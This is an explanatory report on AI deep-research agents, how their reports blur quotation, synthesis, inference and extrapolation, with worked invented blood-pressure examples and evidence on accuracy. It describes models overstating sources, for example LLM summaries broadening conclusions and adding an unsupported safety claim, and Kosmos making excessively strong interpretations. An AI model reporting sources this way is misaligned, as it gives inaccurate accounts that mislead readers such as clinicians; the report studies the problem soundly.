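# Synthesis, inference and extrapolation in AI research reports, and why readers cannot see how a claim was reached

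## How an AI research report is made and what its reader sees

An AI research report is a document that a research agent writes to answer someone's question. The agent is an AI system that plans a search, reads sources or runs analyses, and writes up the results. OpenAI, Google and Mistral offer such agents under the name "deep research", Anthropic calls its version Research, and smaller companies build specialised ones for scientific data. The report looks much like one a junior analyst might hand in, with headings, several pages of confident prose, and links to sources in the text.

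Some statements in an AI research report repeat a claim from a source. Others combine several sources, and others are the model's own conclusions, sometimes about people or years that nobody has studied. All of them appear in the same prose, often with the same kind of link, so readers have trouble telling them apart.

### From a question to a pile of notes

OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API* is a tutorial for developers who want to use the agent from their own software. Its example task is to research the economic impact of semaglutide, a drug for type 2 diabetes and obesity, on healthcare systems worldwide.

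If a user typed that into ChatGPT, an intermediate model would first generate questions to clarify the request and then rewrite it as a longer set of instructions for the research model, according to OpenAI's developer guide. The next step is a plan, which for semaglutide might cover clinical outcomes, cost-effectiveness and prices by region. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both show the plan to the user, who can change it before the research starts.

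Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the next steps in unusual detail, though the system may have changed since June 2025. A lead agent saves the plan to a separate memory and then starts several subagents, typically three to five at once, each with its own part of the question. One might look for trial results while another looks for prices. Each subagent searches, evaluates the results and adjusts its next query. It eventually returns its findings to the lead agent, which decides whether more research is needed.

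Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* estimates that a typical task uses about 80 searches, 250,000 tokens of input and 60,000 tokens of output, where a token is a word or part of one. Sixty thousand tokens would fill a short book, so most of that output is presumably planning and working notes that the user never reads.

Retrieval gives the model text from sources. In the older method, retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches the passages most similar to the query and the model answers from those. Newer agents search in rounds, open pages and look for particular words within them. A passage's similarity to a claim is a poor guide to whether it supports the claim. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, point out that a similarity search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" returns papers that mention both the treatment and the symptom, including papers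 that refute the claim or study something else. A search on semaglutide and hospital costs could return both studies that found savings and studies that found none, and the model would have to sort them.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Anthropic's lead agent saved its plan to memory because the system cut off any context past 200,000 tokens. Agents therefore condense as they work. Subagents pass on their main findings, and on long tasks an agent may summarise the phases it has finished and continue from the summary. Suppose a subagent reads a study that projects savings for American diabetes patients over ten years, and its note to the lead agent reads "semaglutide cuts hospital costs". The note has lost the country, the patients and the word "projects" before drafting begins. Anthropic compares this kind of loss to the game of telephone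 and recommends that subagents save some of their work to files, so that less passes through the lead agent. Rasheed and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that compress an agent's history, which is that the compressed notes help the agent decide what to look up next but do not preserve which evidence supports which claim.

Some agents also run code. Schmid, in *How to use Deep Research with the Gemini API*, lists code execution among the default tools of Google's agent. Kosmos, Edison Scientific's agent for scientific data, is an extreme case. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, and that summaries of the results go into a shared store they call a world model. A statement in such a report may therefore rest on a calculation that no published source contains, so Kosmos cites either a paper or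 a notebook (a file that holds code together with its results) for every statement.

### Where the sentences come from

When drafting starts, the model's context contains the instructions, the notes and whatever source text still fits. The model writes the report one token at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text.

That computation uses the text in the context and the model's parametric knowledge, which is what the model has from its training rather than from the documents it received or found. (The parameters are the billions of numbers that training adjusts.) OpenAI's *Research with ChatGPT* calls this "built-in training knowledge", and OpenAI's *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3* confirms that the research models draw on outside material "in addition to internal knowledge". Nobody could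 simply switch this knowledge off, since the model needs it to read the sources.

The context and the parameters both influence every token the model writes. If the report states that semaglutide imitates a gut hormone, the model may have taken this from a page it opened an hour ago, from pages in its training data, or from both. The wording would be the same in each case, and the finished sentence has no built-in record of where the claim came from.

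The links are supposed to fill that gap. In Anthropic's system, a separate CitationAgent adds them once the research is over, going through the report and the documents to work out where citations belong. According to Anthropic, this ensures that all claims have proper attribution. But the CitationAgent looks for a document that fits a sentence already written, which may not be the document, if there was one, that led the model to write it.

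A citation marker also contains little information. OpenAI's tutorial lists a start and an end position in the report's text, the source's title and its web address, none of which identifies a passage within the source. In the tutorial's sample from the semaglutide report, the opening attributes the drug's rapid rise to its "potent clinical efficacy", adds in brackets that it often brings about 10–15% body weight loss in trials, and then links to an internal document. The marker's recorded position, from character 237 to character 331, covers only the link itself, so it does not show how much of the preceding sentence the document is meant to support.

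### What the system keeps

Every step leaves a record, at least for a while. Most of these records stay with the provider or the developer who called the agent.

| Step | What exists in the system | What a reader of the report usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Rewritten question, research plan | The plan, if the reader is also the person who asked |
| Searching | Queries and lists of results | Sometimes an activity history |
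| Reading | Pages opened, searches within pages | A list of sources |
| Taking notes | Subagents' findings, summaries of earlier phases | Nothing that the main help pages mention |
| Data analysis | Code and its output | Figures and charts; in Kosmos, a link to the notebook |
| Reasoning | The reasoning trace | A summary, or nothing |
| Drafting and citing | Text and citation markers | Prose with links |

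Developers see more than readers do, but not everything. OpenAI cautions that the log entry for a web search usually, but not always, includes the query. Its reference pages list the sources that a search returned and the output of any code as extras that a developer has to request.

The reasoning trace is the text that a model writes while working towards its answer. In it, the model might restate the question, try an approach and drop it, or compare two figures, so the trace may show how the model reached a claim. Claude's reports have a trace because Anthropic turns on extended thinking, its name for this preliminary reasoning, automatically with Research. However, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its documentation for developers, no setting returns the raw text. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but recent Claude models by default return an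 empty field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Several of these models may also refuse if a user asks them to set out their internal reasoning in the answer.

OpenAI's practice is similar. Its tutorial gives developers summaries of the reasoning steps, and the reference pages offer the reasoning tokens themselves in encrypted form. Google sends summaries of its research agent's thoughts only if the developer turns them on. (Whether a full trace would reliably show where a claim came from is a separate problem.)

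### What the main products show in late 2026

OpenAI's tutorial says the research process in ChatGPT is "abstracted away", although users see more than the finished text. MacRumors (2026) reported in February that ChatGPT had gained a fullscreen report viewer, with a table of contents on the left and an expandable list of citations on the right. OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, also describes an activity history that shows how the research progressed. Users can follow a run as it happens and interrupt it. They can also download the report as a Markdown, Word or PDF file, but the help page does not say that the download includes the activity history, so a client who receives the PDF by email may have only the prose and the links.

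The agent's log can be useful. In TechFinitive's *ChatGPT Deep Research just got a lot more useful for businesses*, a reviewer asked for data on people aged 35 to 50. None of the sources used that age band, and the agent's log showed that it would use the closest ones available: 35–54 from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, 35–44 and 45–54 from DataReportal, and 30–49 and 50–64 from the Pew Research Center. A figure for "people aged 35 to 50" could therefore be based partly on people aged 30 or 64. The final report also mentioned the mismatch, which reassured the reviewer. But that mention depended on the model's output, and without it a reader would have had to open the log, or each of the three sources, to notice the mismatch.

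Other products give the reader roughly the same things. In January 2026, Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* said that users could choose sources, edit the plan and export the report to Google Docs. Mistral provides a short summary, a full report with inline citations, and a list of all sources. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* promises "easy-to-check citations so you can trust Claude's findings". None of the help pages from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describes a feature that marks which statements came from a source and which the model worked out.

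A user can ask the agent to mark its estimates. Google suggests telling its agent to state when figures for 2025 are projections or unavailable "rather than estimating". The advice is sensible, but users would have little need for it if the agent reliably flagged its estimates without being asked.

### One sentence, several claims

The reader lacks provenance, which is the record of a claim's sources and the steps between them and the claim. A claim here means one statement that a checker can judge true or false. Rasheed and colleagues argue that even the full logs fall short of provenance. The logs record queries, papers and code, so a developer can inspect what the agent did, but they don't link each claim to its evidence. Running the agent again does not recover those links, because the model may make different choices the second time. Anthropic's engineers found that their own agents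 varied between runs, even with identical prompts.

In the opening of the semaglutide sample, a single link covers at least three claims: that the drug rose quickly, that people in trials often lost 10–15% of their body weight, and that the drug's efficacy explains its rise. A source supports a claim if accepting the source gives a reason to accept the claim, and a document about clinical trials could support the weight loss figure without mentioning sales. The explanation may well be right, but the link doesn't show whether one source stated it, several sources together support it, or the model concluded it.

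## Synthesis, inference and extrapolation defined

The opening sentence of the semaglutide report combined a figure that anyone could look up with an explanation that the model may have worked out itself, so a single label for the whole sentence would be wrong about one of them. Labels have to apply to individual claims, which means a person or program must first split the sentences into claims.

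### From sentences to claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method built at Microsoft Research for extracting factual claims from an answer to a question. A language model works through the answer one sentence at a time, with the question and some neighbouring sentences as context. It first decides whether the sentence contains anything that evidence could confirm or refute. If the sentence mixes fact and opinion, the model rewrites it without the opinion.

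The model then looks for wording that allows more than one reading. If the context would lead a group of readers to agree on one reading, the model rewrites the sentence to make that reading explicit. If not, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. One kind of ambiguity is especially relevant to research reports. In an example from the paper, John stresses the support he had from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". John may have talked about mentorship, or the writer may have added that thought. This construction is common in AI prose, and in a report it can attach the model's own interpretation to a source's finding in the same sentence.

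Finally, the model splits what remains into claims that a reader can understand without the rest of the answer, putting any missing context it adds in square brackets. For example, if the question was about celebrities' views on the Middle East and the answer contains the sentence "John has called for peace", Claimify may return "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets mark words that the model inferred from the question or the context. Metropolitansky and Larson regard such content as inherently less reliable than what the sentence states outright.

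Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but one could also extract "California exists". When sorting claims by how the writer reached them, it seems enough to stop once every part of a claim would get the same label.

Claimify rarely distorts the text it splits into claims. In the tests, GPT-4o judged that 99% of 12,406 claims followed from the original sentence, its context and the question. In a check of 80 claims from four methods, it disagreed with the researchers' labels on five. The original text was an AI-written answer, so the 99% figure doesn't measure whether the answer was true or whether any cited paper supported it.

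Splitting can also make a claim broader. In another of the paper's examples, John Smith supports government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a fact-checker might find him opposing regulation of healthcare and mark the claim false. When Metropolitansky and Larson restored the missing context and searched for evidence again, the verdict changed for about 12% of Claimify's claims. In a medical report, the lost words could easily be an age range or a dose, and the split claim would then be an extrapolation that isn't in the report.

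### Five kinds of statement

Suppose a checker now has one claim and the sources that might back it. In the table below, S stands for what the sources state and c for the claim. K stands for any bridging premises, the usually unstated assumptions that take a reader from the sources to the claim. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", the strictest kind of support. If everything on the left is true, the claim on the right must be true. The symbol ⊭ means "does not entail". D(c) is the set of cases the claim covers, and D(S) is the set the studies covered.

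| Kind | What it is | Question for the checker | Formal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The words of one source | Do the words appear in one source? | c is part of one source's text |
| Summary | The content of one source in fewer or different words | Does that source alone guarantee the claim? | s ⊨ c for one source s in S |
| Synthesis | Several sources combined into a statement that goes no further than they do together | Does every part of the claim appear in some source, with nothing added in the joining? | S ⊨ c, though no single source entails c |
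| Inference | A conclusion that no source states, reached by reasoning from what the sources state | Which bridging premise does the claim need? | S ⊭ c, but S and K together ⊨ c |
| Extrapolation | An inference that applies a finding outside the population, range, period or conditions that the studies covered | Does the claim cover cases outside those studied? | D(c) is not contained in D(S) |

The subagent's note that "semaglutide cuts hospital costs" would fail the test for a summary, because the note could be wrong even if the study behind it is right.

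Any claim can pass the test for an inference, because some K will always connect it to the sources. A person could get from a weight-loss trial to "semaglutide cures baldness" by adding the premise "if this trial is right, semaglutide cures baldness". So the existence of a K doesn't show whether an inference is good. The test is useful because whoever applies it has to write the premise down, and a reader can then ask what evidence there is for it. If the only premise that works restates the claim, the sources have contributed nothing.

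Sources that disagree cause another problem, because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. A study that found savings and a study that found none would together entail any claim. Reading each source as a report of what its authors found avoids this. "The first study found savings" and "the second study found none" can both be true, and "the studies disagree" is an acceptable synthesis of them.

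Extrapolation is hard to define because it depends on which cases the studies covered. A trial measures only its own participants, but it seems sensible to also count the wider group they represent, such as adults of the same ages with the same condition. Otherwise, nearly every practical statement would be an extrapolation, and the label would be useless. Moving from the participants to that wider group still takes reasoning, but statisticians have tools for it, such as confidence intervals. Those tools can't give a margin of error for groups that the trial left out.

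Every extrapolation also needs the premise that the new cases resemble the old ones closely enough. This is why the table defines extrapolation as a type of inference.

All five labels describe how a claim got from the sources into the report, not how the researchers reached their own conclusions. If researchers speculate in a trial paper that their drug should also help people over 80, and an AI report copies the sentence, the report contains a quotation of an extrapolation. A reader who saw only the label "quotation" might think the claim is safer than it is.

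### An invented example

The three studies in this example are invented. Trial A tests a new blood pressure tablet on 120 adults aged 40 to 65 and finds a fall of 6 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) over 12 weeks. Trial B tests the same tablet for 12 weeks on 200 adults aged 45 to 70 and finds a fall of 4 mmHg. Study C follows patients on older drugs for several years and links each 10 mmHg fall to 20% fewer heart attacks and strokes.

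An AI report might turn these into one sentence, followed by links to all three studies: "The tablet lowers blood pressure by 4.75 mmHg and prevents about 10% of heart attacks and strokes, with benefits that extend to patients over 80."

The 4.75 is a synthesis. It is the mean of the two falls, weighted by the size of each trial:

(120 × 6 + 200 × 4) ÷ 320 = 4.75

Neither trial contains this number, but every figure in the calculation comes from one of them, so a reader can check the arithmetic.

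The 10% is an inference. According to study C, a fall of 10 mmHg leaves 80% as many heart attacks and strokes as before. A fall of 4.75 mmHg is 0.475 of that step, so the calculation is 0.8 to the power 0.475. This comes to about 0.90, or 10% fewer events. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion also depends on several premises that none of the studies establishes:

- Lower blood pressure caused the reduction in study C and did not merely accompany it.
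- A fall from the new tablet protects people as much as the same fall from the older drugs, and the tablet has no other effect on the risk of a heart attack or stroke.
- The relationship also holds for falls smaller than 10 mmHg, with the same proportional effect for each unit.
- The patients in the trials would respond like the patients in study C.
- The fall after 12 weeks lasts for years.

Some of these premises matter more than others. If the benefit followed a straight line instead of a power, the answer would hardly change, to 9.5%. But if the fall shrank to 2 mmHg once the trials were over, the answer would drop to about 4%. A reader who has the list of premises can therefore see what to check, in this case by looking for a longer trial of the tablet.

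The benefit for people over 80 is an extrapolation, because the oldest participant in either trial was 70. The claim assumes that the tablet also lowers blood pressure in people over 80, that lower blood pressure protects them as it protects younger patients, and that the tablet doesn't cause problems that are rare at 60 but common at 85. These assumptions may all be true, but trials A and B provide no evidence for or against them. The sentence still links to both trials for this claim, just as it does for the 4.75.

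### Deduction, induction and abduction

Logicians commonly distinguish three ways of reasoning, and the invented studies can illustrate each of them.

In a deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. Calculating the 4.75 is a deduction, and so is calculating the 10% once someone grants all the premises in the list.

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Concluding from 320 participants that the tablet would lower blood pressure in other adults between 40 and 70 is an induction. The claim about people over 80 is also an induction, but a riskier one, because they are older than the participants and age could affect the result.

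Abduction means inferring the best explanation for a fact. The fall was smaller in trial B, where the participants were somewhat older, so a model might conclude that the tablet works less well with age. That is a reasonable guess, but lower starting blood pressure, more missed doses or chance could also explain the difference. The bridging premise in an abduction is that no other explanation fits better, and a report can hardly support that premise without mentioning the alternatives. The claim that semaglutide's efficacy explains its rapid rise has the same form, if the model worked it out itself.

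The age explanation would also weaken the extrapolation to people over 80, since a tablet that works less well at 70 might do little at 85. A report could contain both claims a few paragraphs apart. A reader would be more likely to notice the conflict if the report marked the age explanation as an abduction and the claim about people over 80 as an extrapolation.

Adding enough premises turns any induction or abduction into a deduction. For example, "the tablet worked in these adults" and "people over 80 respond as these adults did" together entail that the tablet works in people over 80. The argument is now valid, and the only doubt is whether the second premise is true. The formal test for inference works the same way.

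### Hard cases

The pooled figure of 4.75 depends on how the trials are weighted. A plain average of 6 and 4 is 5, and researchers usually weight trials by the precision of their results rather than simply by size, which might give a third figure. Since the same two trials permit several defensible figures, the trials alone cannot entail that any one of them is "the" effect of the tablet.

The trials do entail the narrower claim that the size-weighted mean of the two falls is 4.75 mmHg, so that claim is a synthesis. "The tablet lowers blood pressure by 4.75 mmHg" is an inference, because it needs the bridging premise that weighting by size is the right way to combine these trials. Only a few words about the method separate the two claims, and a model writing smooth prose may well leave them out.

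Adding 120 and 200 requires no bridging premise, because the rules of arithmetic hold whatever the studies found. "The two trials had 320 participants between them" is therefore a synthesis if it counts enrolments. If it means 320 different people, it assumes that nobody took part in both trials. Sums and percentages often depend on small unstated assumptions like this, such as that two hospitals define "readmission" the same way or that two cost figures are in dollars of the same year. Checking the arithmetic is usually quicker than checking that the figures are comparable.

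Suppose one paper reports that everyone in trial A took a 10 mg dose, and a safety review reports that nobody who took 10 mg in any trial fainted. It follows that nobody in trial A fainted, though neither paper states this. A logician would call this conclusion an inference, since deduction is a form of inference.

Under the formal test it is a synthesis, because the two papers entail it without help. This is the more useful answer for a checker. Someone who has confirmed both papers and followed the logic has nothing left to investigate, whereas someone who has confirmed all three studies behind the 10% still has five premises to consider. The claim may be new to everyone who reads it, but it goes no further than the two papers do together. (It does require "10 mg" to mean the same thing in both papers. If a checker has any reason to doubt that, the assumption belongs in K and the claim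 becomes an inference.)

"The tablet was effective in adults aged 40 to 70" describes what happened in the trials. "The tablet is effective" leaves out the age range and the trials, and sets no time limit. A charitable reader will take it to mean "in people like the participants", which is an ordinary induction. Another reader will take it to mean "in people with high blood pressure", which includes people over 80, pregnant women and patients with kidney disease.

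Readers cannot tell from the wording which reading is correct. Changing the tense is one of the easiest ways to extrapolate without noticing, and editors may see it as a matter of style. It is safer to treat the general version as an extrapolation unless the surrounding text names the group. A checker has to compare the claim with the source for changes in tense and missing qualifiers, as well as for differences in numbers.

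The inference about heart attacks and strokes depends on the premise that a fall seen after 12 weeks will last for years. This extends the finding beyond the period the trials covered, so the 10% figure is also an extrapolation, even if everyone it applies to is between 40 and 70.

Extrapolation is a type of inference, so the claim can be both. But calling it only an inference would be misleading. A good label would also show how the claim goes beyond the studies. The 10% would be labelled "extrapolation, time" and the part about people over 80 "extrapolation, age", because a cardiologist might accept one and reject the other.

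### How existing label sets compare

Several research teams have devised labels for AI-generated or source-based text, but they did so for different purposes, and their labels do not correspond exactly.

*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) labels how each sentence of a text relates to its source sentences. The labels are quotation, compression, inference and "other", which is mainly for negation and contradiction. Compression includes summary and what the annotation guidelines call fusion, in which a sentence combines information from several places. Inference includes expansion, which adds detail, and generalisation, which makes a specific statement broader. An extrapolation would therefore be labelled as inference, and so would a conclusion that stays well within the evidence.

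People find these labels hard to apply. Eight graduate students spent about 510 hours labeling some 5,200 sentences, starting from suggestions by GPT-4o. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the type of relationship ranged from 0.49 to 0.62, depending on the language and the number of documents. Their agreement on which source sentences were relevant was higher, at 0.60 to 0.74.

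The definitions may be partly responsible. The paper's main text puts paraphrase under compression, but the guidelines for the annotators put it under quotation.

GPT-4o had trouble too. Of 672 inferences, it labelled 311 as compression and only 299 correctly, even when software had already retrieved the likely source sentences for it. This is a troubling kind of error, because it makes a conclusion that somebody has to evaluate look like a summary that somebody only has to look up. (GPT-4o is an old model by now, so current models may do better.)

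Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, use the same labels without "other", and they train a model to attach them as it writes. Their instructions to annotators define "inference" broadly, to include reasoning that joins several source sentences, facts gathered from different documents, and commonsense conclusions that "extend but do not contradict" the evidence. Gathering facts from different documents may just be synthesis, and a conclusion that extends the evidence could be an extrapolation. The instructions also require the cited sentences to fully support the claim, without unsupported outside facts. Annotators presumably decide for themselves whether a bridging premise is common sense or an outside fact.

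*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies sentences by where their content came from. A sentence may repeat the user's query, draw on the retrieved passages, follow from earlier sentences in the response, or use information from the model's training. In 1,200 answers from four models, human annotators assigned 0.6% of sentences to the query, 87.0% to retrieval, 9.3% to the response and 3.1% to the model. The response category includes arithmetic and logical steps, such as using figures given earlier in the answer to calculate the calories in an Oreo without its filling.

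None of the five kinds defined above matches the model category, because they all start from sources. One example of the category is the molecular formula of phenol, given in an answer whose retrieved passages mention only the molar mass. The formula is correct, but no citation to those passages could support it.

Agreement between annotators was almost perfect here, at 0.98 on a similar scale. One reason may be the rule that any sentence with at least partial support from the retrieved passages counts as retrieval, which settles many awkward cases in advance. Xu and colleagues discuss a sentence about a network hub and a network switch, where the cited passage supports only the part about the hub. Under the rule, the sentence would still count as retrieval. The 87% is therefore the share of sentences that draw on the passages at all, and the share fully supported by them could be much lower.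 Splitting the sentences into claims first would show the difference.

Rasheed and colleagues propose Auditable Autonomous Research (AAR), a standard that labels every reasoning step as deduction, induction or synthesis, but they do not define these types. In their worked example, an agent researches whether giving a language model retrieved documents makes its long answers more accurate. One of the agent's claims, "Improvements generalize across model sizes and domains", has the form of an extrapolation, and one of the retrieved sources contradicts it. Induction would be the closest label for such a step, but it would also cover a routine generalisation from a sample.

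Mitchener and colleagues sorted statements from Kosmos reports by whether they were based on a data analysis, the literature or an interpretation of the two.

The table shows where the claims from the blood pressure example would probably go in each set. None of these teams has labelled the example, so the last three columns are estimates based on the definitions.

| Label set | Labels | Mean fall of 4.75 mmHg | About 10% fewer events | Benefit over 80 |
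|---|---|---|---|---|
| TROVE, by Zhu and colleagues | Quotation, compression, inference, other | Compression or inference | Inference | Inference |
| GenProve, by Wei and colleagues | Quotation, compression, inference | Inference | Inference | Inference, or rejected as unsupported |
| CiteEval, by Xu and colleagues | Query, retrieval, response, model | Retrieval | Retrieval or response | Retrieval or model |
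| AAR, by Rasheed and colleagues | Deduction, induction, synthesis | Synthesis or deduction | Deduction or induction | Induction |
| Kosmos, by Mitchener and colleagues | Data analysis, literature, interpretation | Data analysis or literature | Interpretation | Interpretation |

None of the five sets has a separate label for extrapolation. In most of them, the claim about people over 80 could receive the same label as the 10%, and under GenProve's definitions all three claims could count as inference. A reader who saw only the label "inference" would not know whether to check the arithmetic or ask a geriatrician if the claim is plausible.

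One older label set does use the word, but in a different sense. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) classifies citations as attributable, contradictory or "extrapolatory", where "extrapolatory" means only that the reference lacks enough information to support the statement. In one example, the statement that the apostle Paul had a thorn in his side cites an article about thorn, a letter of the Old English alphabet. This is a wrong citation, not an extension of the article's findings to new cases. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) uses the clearer terms "insufficient" and "irrelevant" for citations that fail to support a statement without contradicting it.

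Mitchener and colleagues also use the word "synthesis" for the interpretive statements in Kosmos reports, which scientists judged accurate less often than the other two groups of statements. These statements explain a new data analysis in light of published papers, and they usually go further than the data and the papers do together. Most are therefore inferences by the definitions above, and some are probably extrapolations. The error rate for "synthesis" in Kosmos is a poor guide to how often a model makes mistakes when it only combines the results of two trials.

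## How often each kind of statement is wrong

Sorting statements by kind is only worth the effort if some kinds are wrong more often than others. The evaluation of Kosmos provides unusually direct evidence on this, because Mitchener and colleagues separately measured the accuracy of its data analyses, statements from the literature and interpretations.

### Kosmos, by type of statement

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports that they regarded as representative. Expert scientists checked each statement without access to the code or papers that Kosmos had cited for it. They found 79.4% of all the statements accurate, but a much smaller share of the interpretations.

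| Type of statement | Reported accuracy | Counts that fit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36% to 77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71% to 86% |

The paper gives the percentages and the total but not the counts, so those in the third column are reconstructed. The smallest groups that could produce the three percentages have 55, 28 and 19 statements. These add up to 102, the paper's total, so no other set of counts fits, assuming that every statement belonged to one type and the percentages were rounded correctly.

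The last column shows how much uncertainty comes from having so few statements, using Wilson's method, which works well for small samples. With 11 of 19 interpretations accurate, Kosmos's true accuracy on interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

Interpretations seem to be less accurate than the rest. Eight of the 19 interpretations (42%) were wrong, compared with 13 of the other 83 statements (16%). If there were no real difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. But the test assumes that the statements are independent, and these came from only three reports, where one mistake can affect several statements. The 13 other errors were in data analyses or statements from the literature, so someone who checked only the interpretations would have missed most of the 21 errors.

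Two researchers from Mitchener et al. wrote in Edison Scientific's announcement that 79.4% of Kosmos's "conclusions" are accurate. That figure covers every statement in the sample, including routine calculations. For conclusions in the usual sense, accuracy is closer to 57.9%. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of statements. If half of a report's statements were interpretations, about 71% of the report would be accurate at the same error rates.

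### What the experts judged

The experts had different instructions for each type of statement. For a data analysis, they analyzed the same dataset themselves and checked whether their results supported the statement's central idea, allowing for small differences in the numbers. For a statement from the literature, they searched for papers themselves and could accept the statement if some parts had support and the evidence on others was inconclusive. For an interpretation, they read a summary of the relevant context, assumed it was correct, and judged whether the statement was a reasonable inference from it.

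For data analyses and the literature, this comes close to measuring truth. It doesn't measure whether the source Kosmos cited supports the statement, which is studied in separate research. An expert might find good evidence in a paper Kosmos never opened and mark the statement as accurate, even if the cited paper was about something else.

The 57.9% measures only how often the step from the context to the conclusion was reasonable, so an interpretation could pass even if it started from a faulty calculation. Data analyses are right 85.5% of the time. If an interpretation depends on one analysis, and the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that the analysis is right and the step from it is reasonable is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50%. If it depends on two, the chance falls to about 42%.

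But an interpretation that the experts rejected isn't necessarily false. One report concerned mice that cool down when researchers activate certain neurons. The cooling protects their brains from injury. Kosmos found that lipids with polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane lipids in the cooled mice, compared with 30.0% in mice that had the same treatment but stayed warm. Kosmos concluded that the shift pointed to membranes changing their composition to adapt to the cold.

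The expert who checked this wasn't convinced that a difference of one percentage point mattered, particularly since the control mice were in between, at 30.6%, and did not differ significantly from either group. The expert added that more detailed data might support the interpretation. "Refuted" here meant that the evidence was insufficient. The conclusion depended on the premise that so small a shift affects how membranes work, and nothing in the report supported that premise.

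Another interpretation from the same experiment passed. Kosmos found that two substances rose together only in the cooled mice, and concluded that this depended on temperature, not just on the neurons. Researchers had activated the neurons in both groups, and the key difference between the groups was temperature, so the premise linking the finding to the conclusion came from the experiment's design.

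Kosmos's main conclusion about these mice was that the cooled brains were recycling existing material into nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and not making more of them from scratch. Kosmos ruled out new production because the amounts of raw material and finished product were not strongly correlated. But Mitchener and colleagues themselves point out that the dataset contained only steady-state levels, meaning the amount of each substance at one moment. To tell the two pathways apart, researchers would need to measure how fast material moves through them.

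Human researchers who had analysed the same data also concluded that recycling had increased, so that claim may well be right. The claim about new production went beyond what the data could show, even if every calculation behind it was correct. A reader who followed the link to the notebook would find code that ran and a correlation that was indeed weak.

Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos does badly on interpretations because it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. This fits the membrane example, where Kosmos proposed a mechanism based on a tiny but statistically significant difference, though not the nucleotide example, where the question couldn't be answered from the data. The evaluators' broader complaint that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims applies to both examples.

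### Summaries that go further than their source

Readers can at least recognise Kosmos's interpretations as conclusions, but a model can also go beyond a source while appearing only to summarise it. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most summarised abstracts from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*, and 600 summarised full medical articles.

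Two researchers classified each text by whether its conclusions included at least one of three kinds of broad statement:

- A generic, which describes a whole category in the present tense without a number or a word like "many", such as "parental warmth is protective".
- Any other result in the present tense, which suggests that it holds beyond the people in the study.
- A recommendation, such as that doctors should offer a treatment.

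A statement that is broader than its source is an inference, often an extrapolation, even if it appears in a summary.

The table shows how many texts contained a broad conclusion when several of the newer models summarised the same 100 medical abstracts. For the last column, the prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
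| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

One of the original abstracts was about dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. Its authors concluded that two specified weekly doses improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in this group. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the body mass index result, and added a claim of safety that is not in the original conclusion.

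Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to draw broad conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, just as people who try not to think of something often think of it more, but they didn't test this. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% at 0 compared with 0.7.

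Peters and Chin-Yee also compared several models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). This doesn't mean that broad conclusions were 4.85 times as common. If 25% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, about 62% of the models' summaries would have, which is about two and a half times as often.

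Utrecht University's news item *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* broadened the study's result to "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure applies to one model, LLaMA 3.3, when it was asked for accuracy. In that test, 93 summaries and 20 abstracts contained conclusions that the researchers had classified as broad, not inaccurate.

### Exaggeration or reasonable inference

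In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study detects departures from cautious wording but cannot separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. He argues that abstracts in elite medical journals are deliberately restrained, and that scientists generalise much more freely in their discussion sections. Readers expect a summary to help them make sense of the findings, so some generalisation may be part of summarising.

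Peters and Chin-Yee's percentages aren't error rates, because they didn't assess whether the broader conclusions were justified, and they accept that science depends on generalising. Their examples also vary a great deal. In one, an abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but still specified adults with obesity, a change few doctors would object to.

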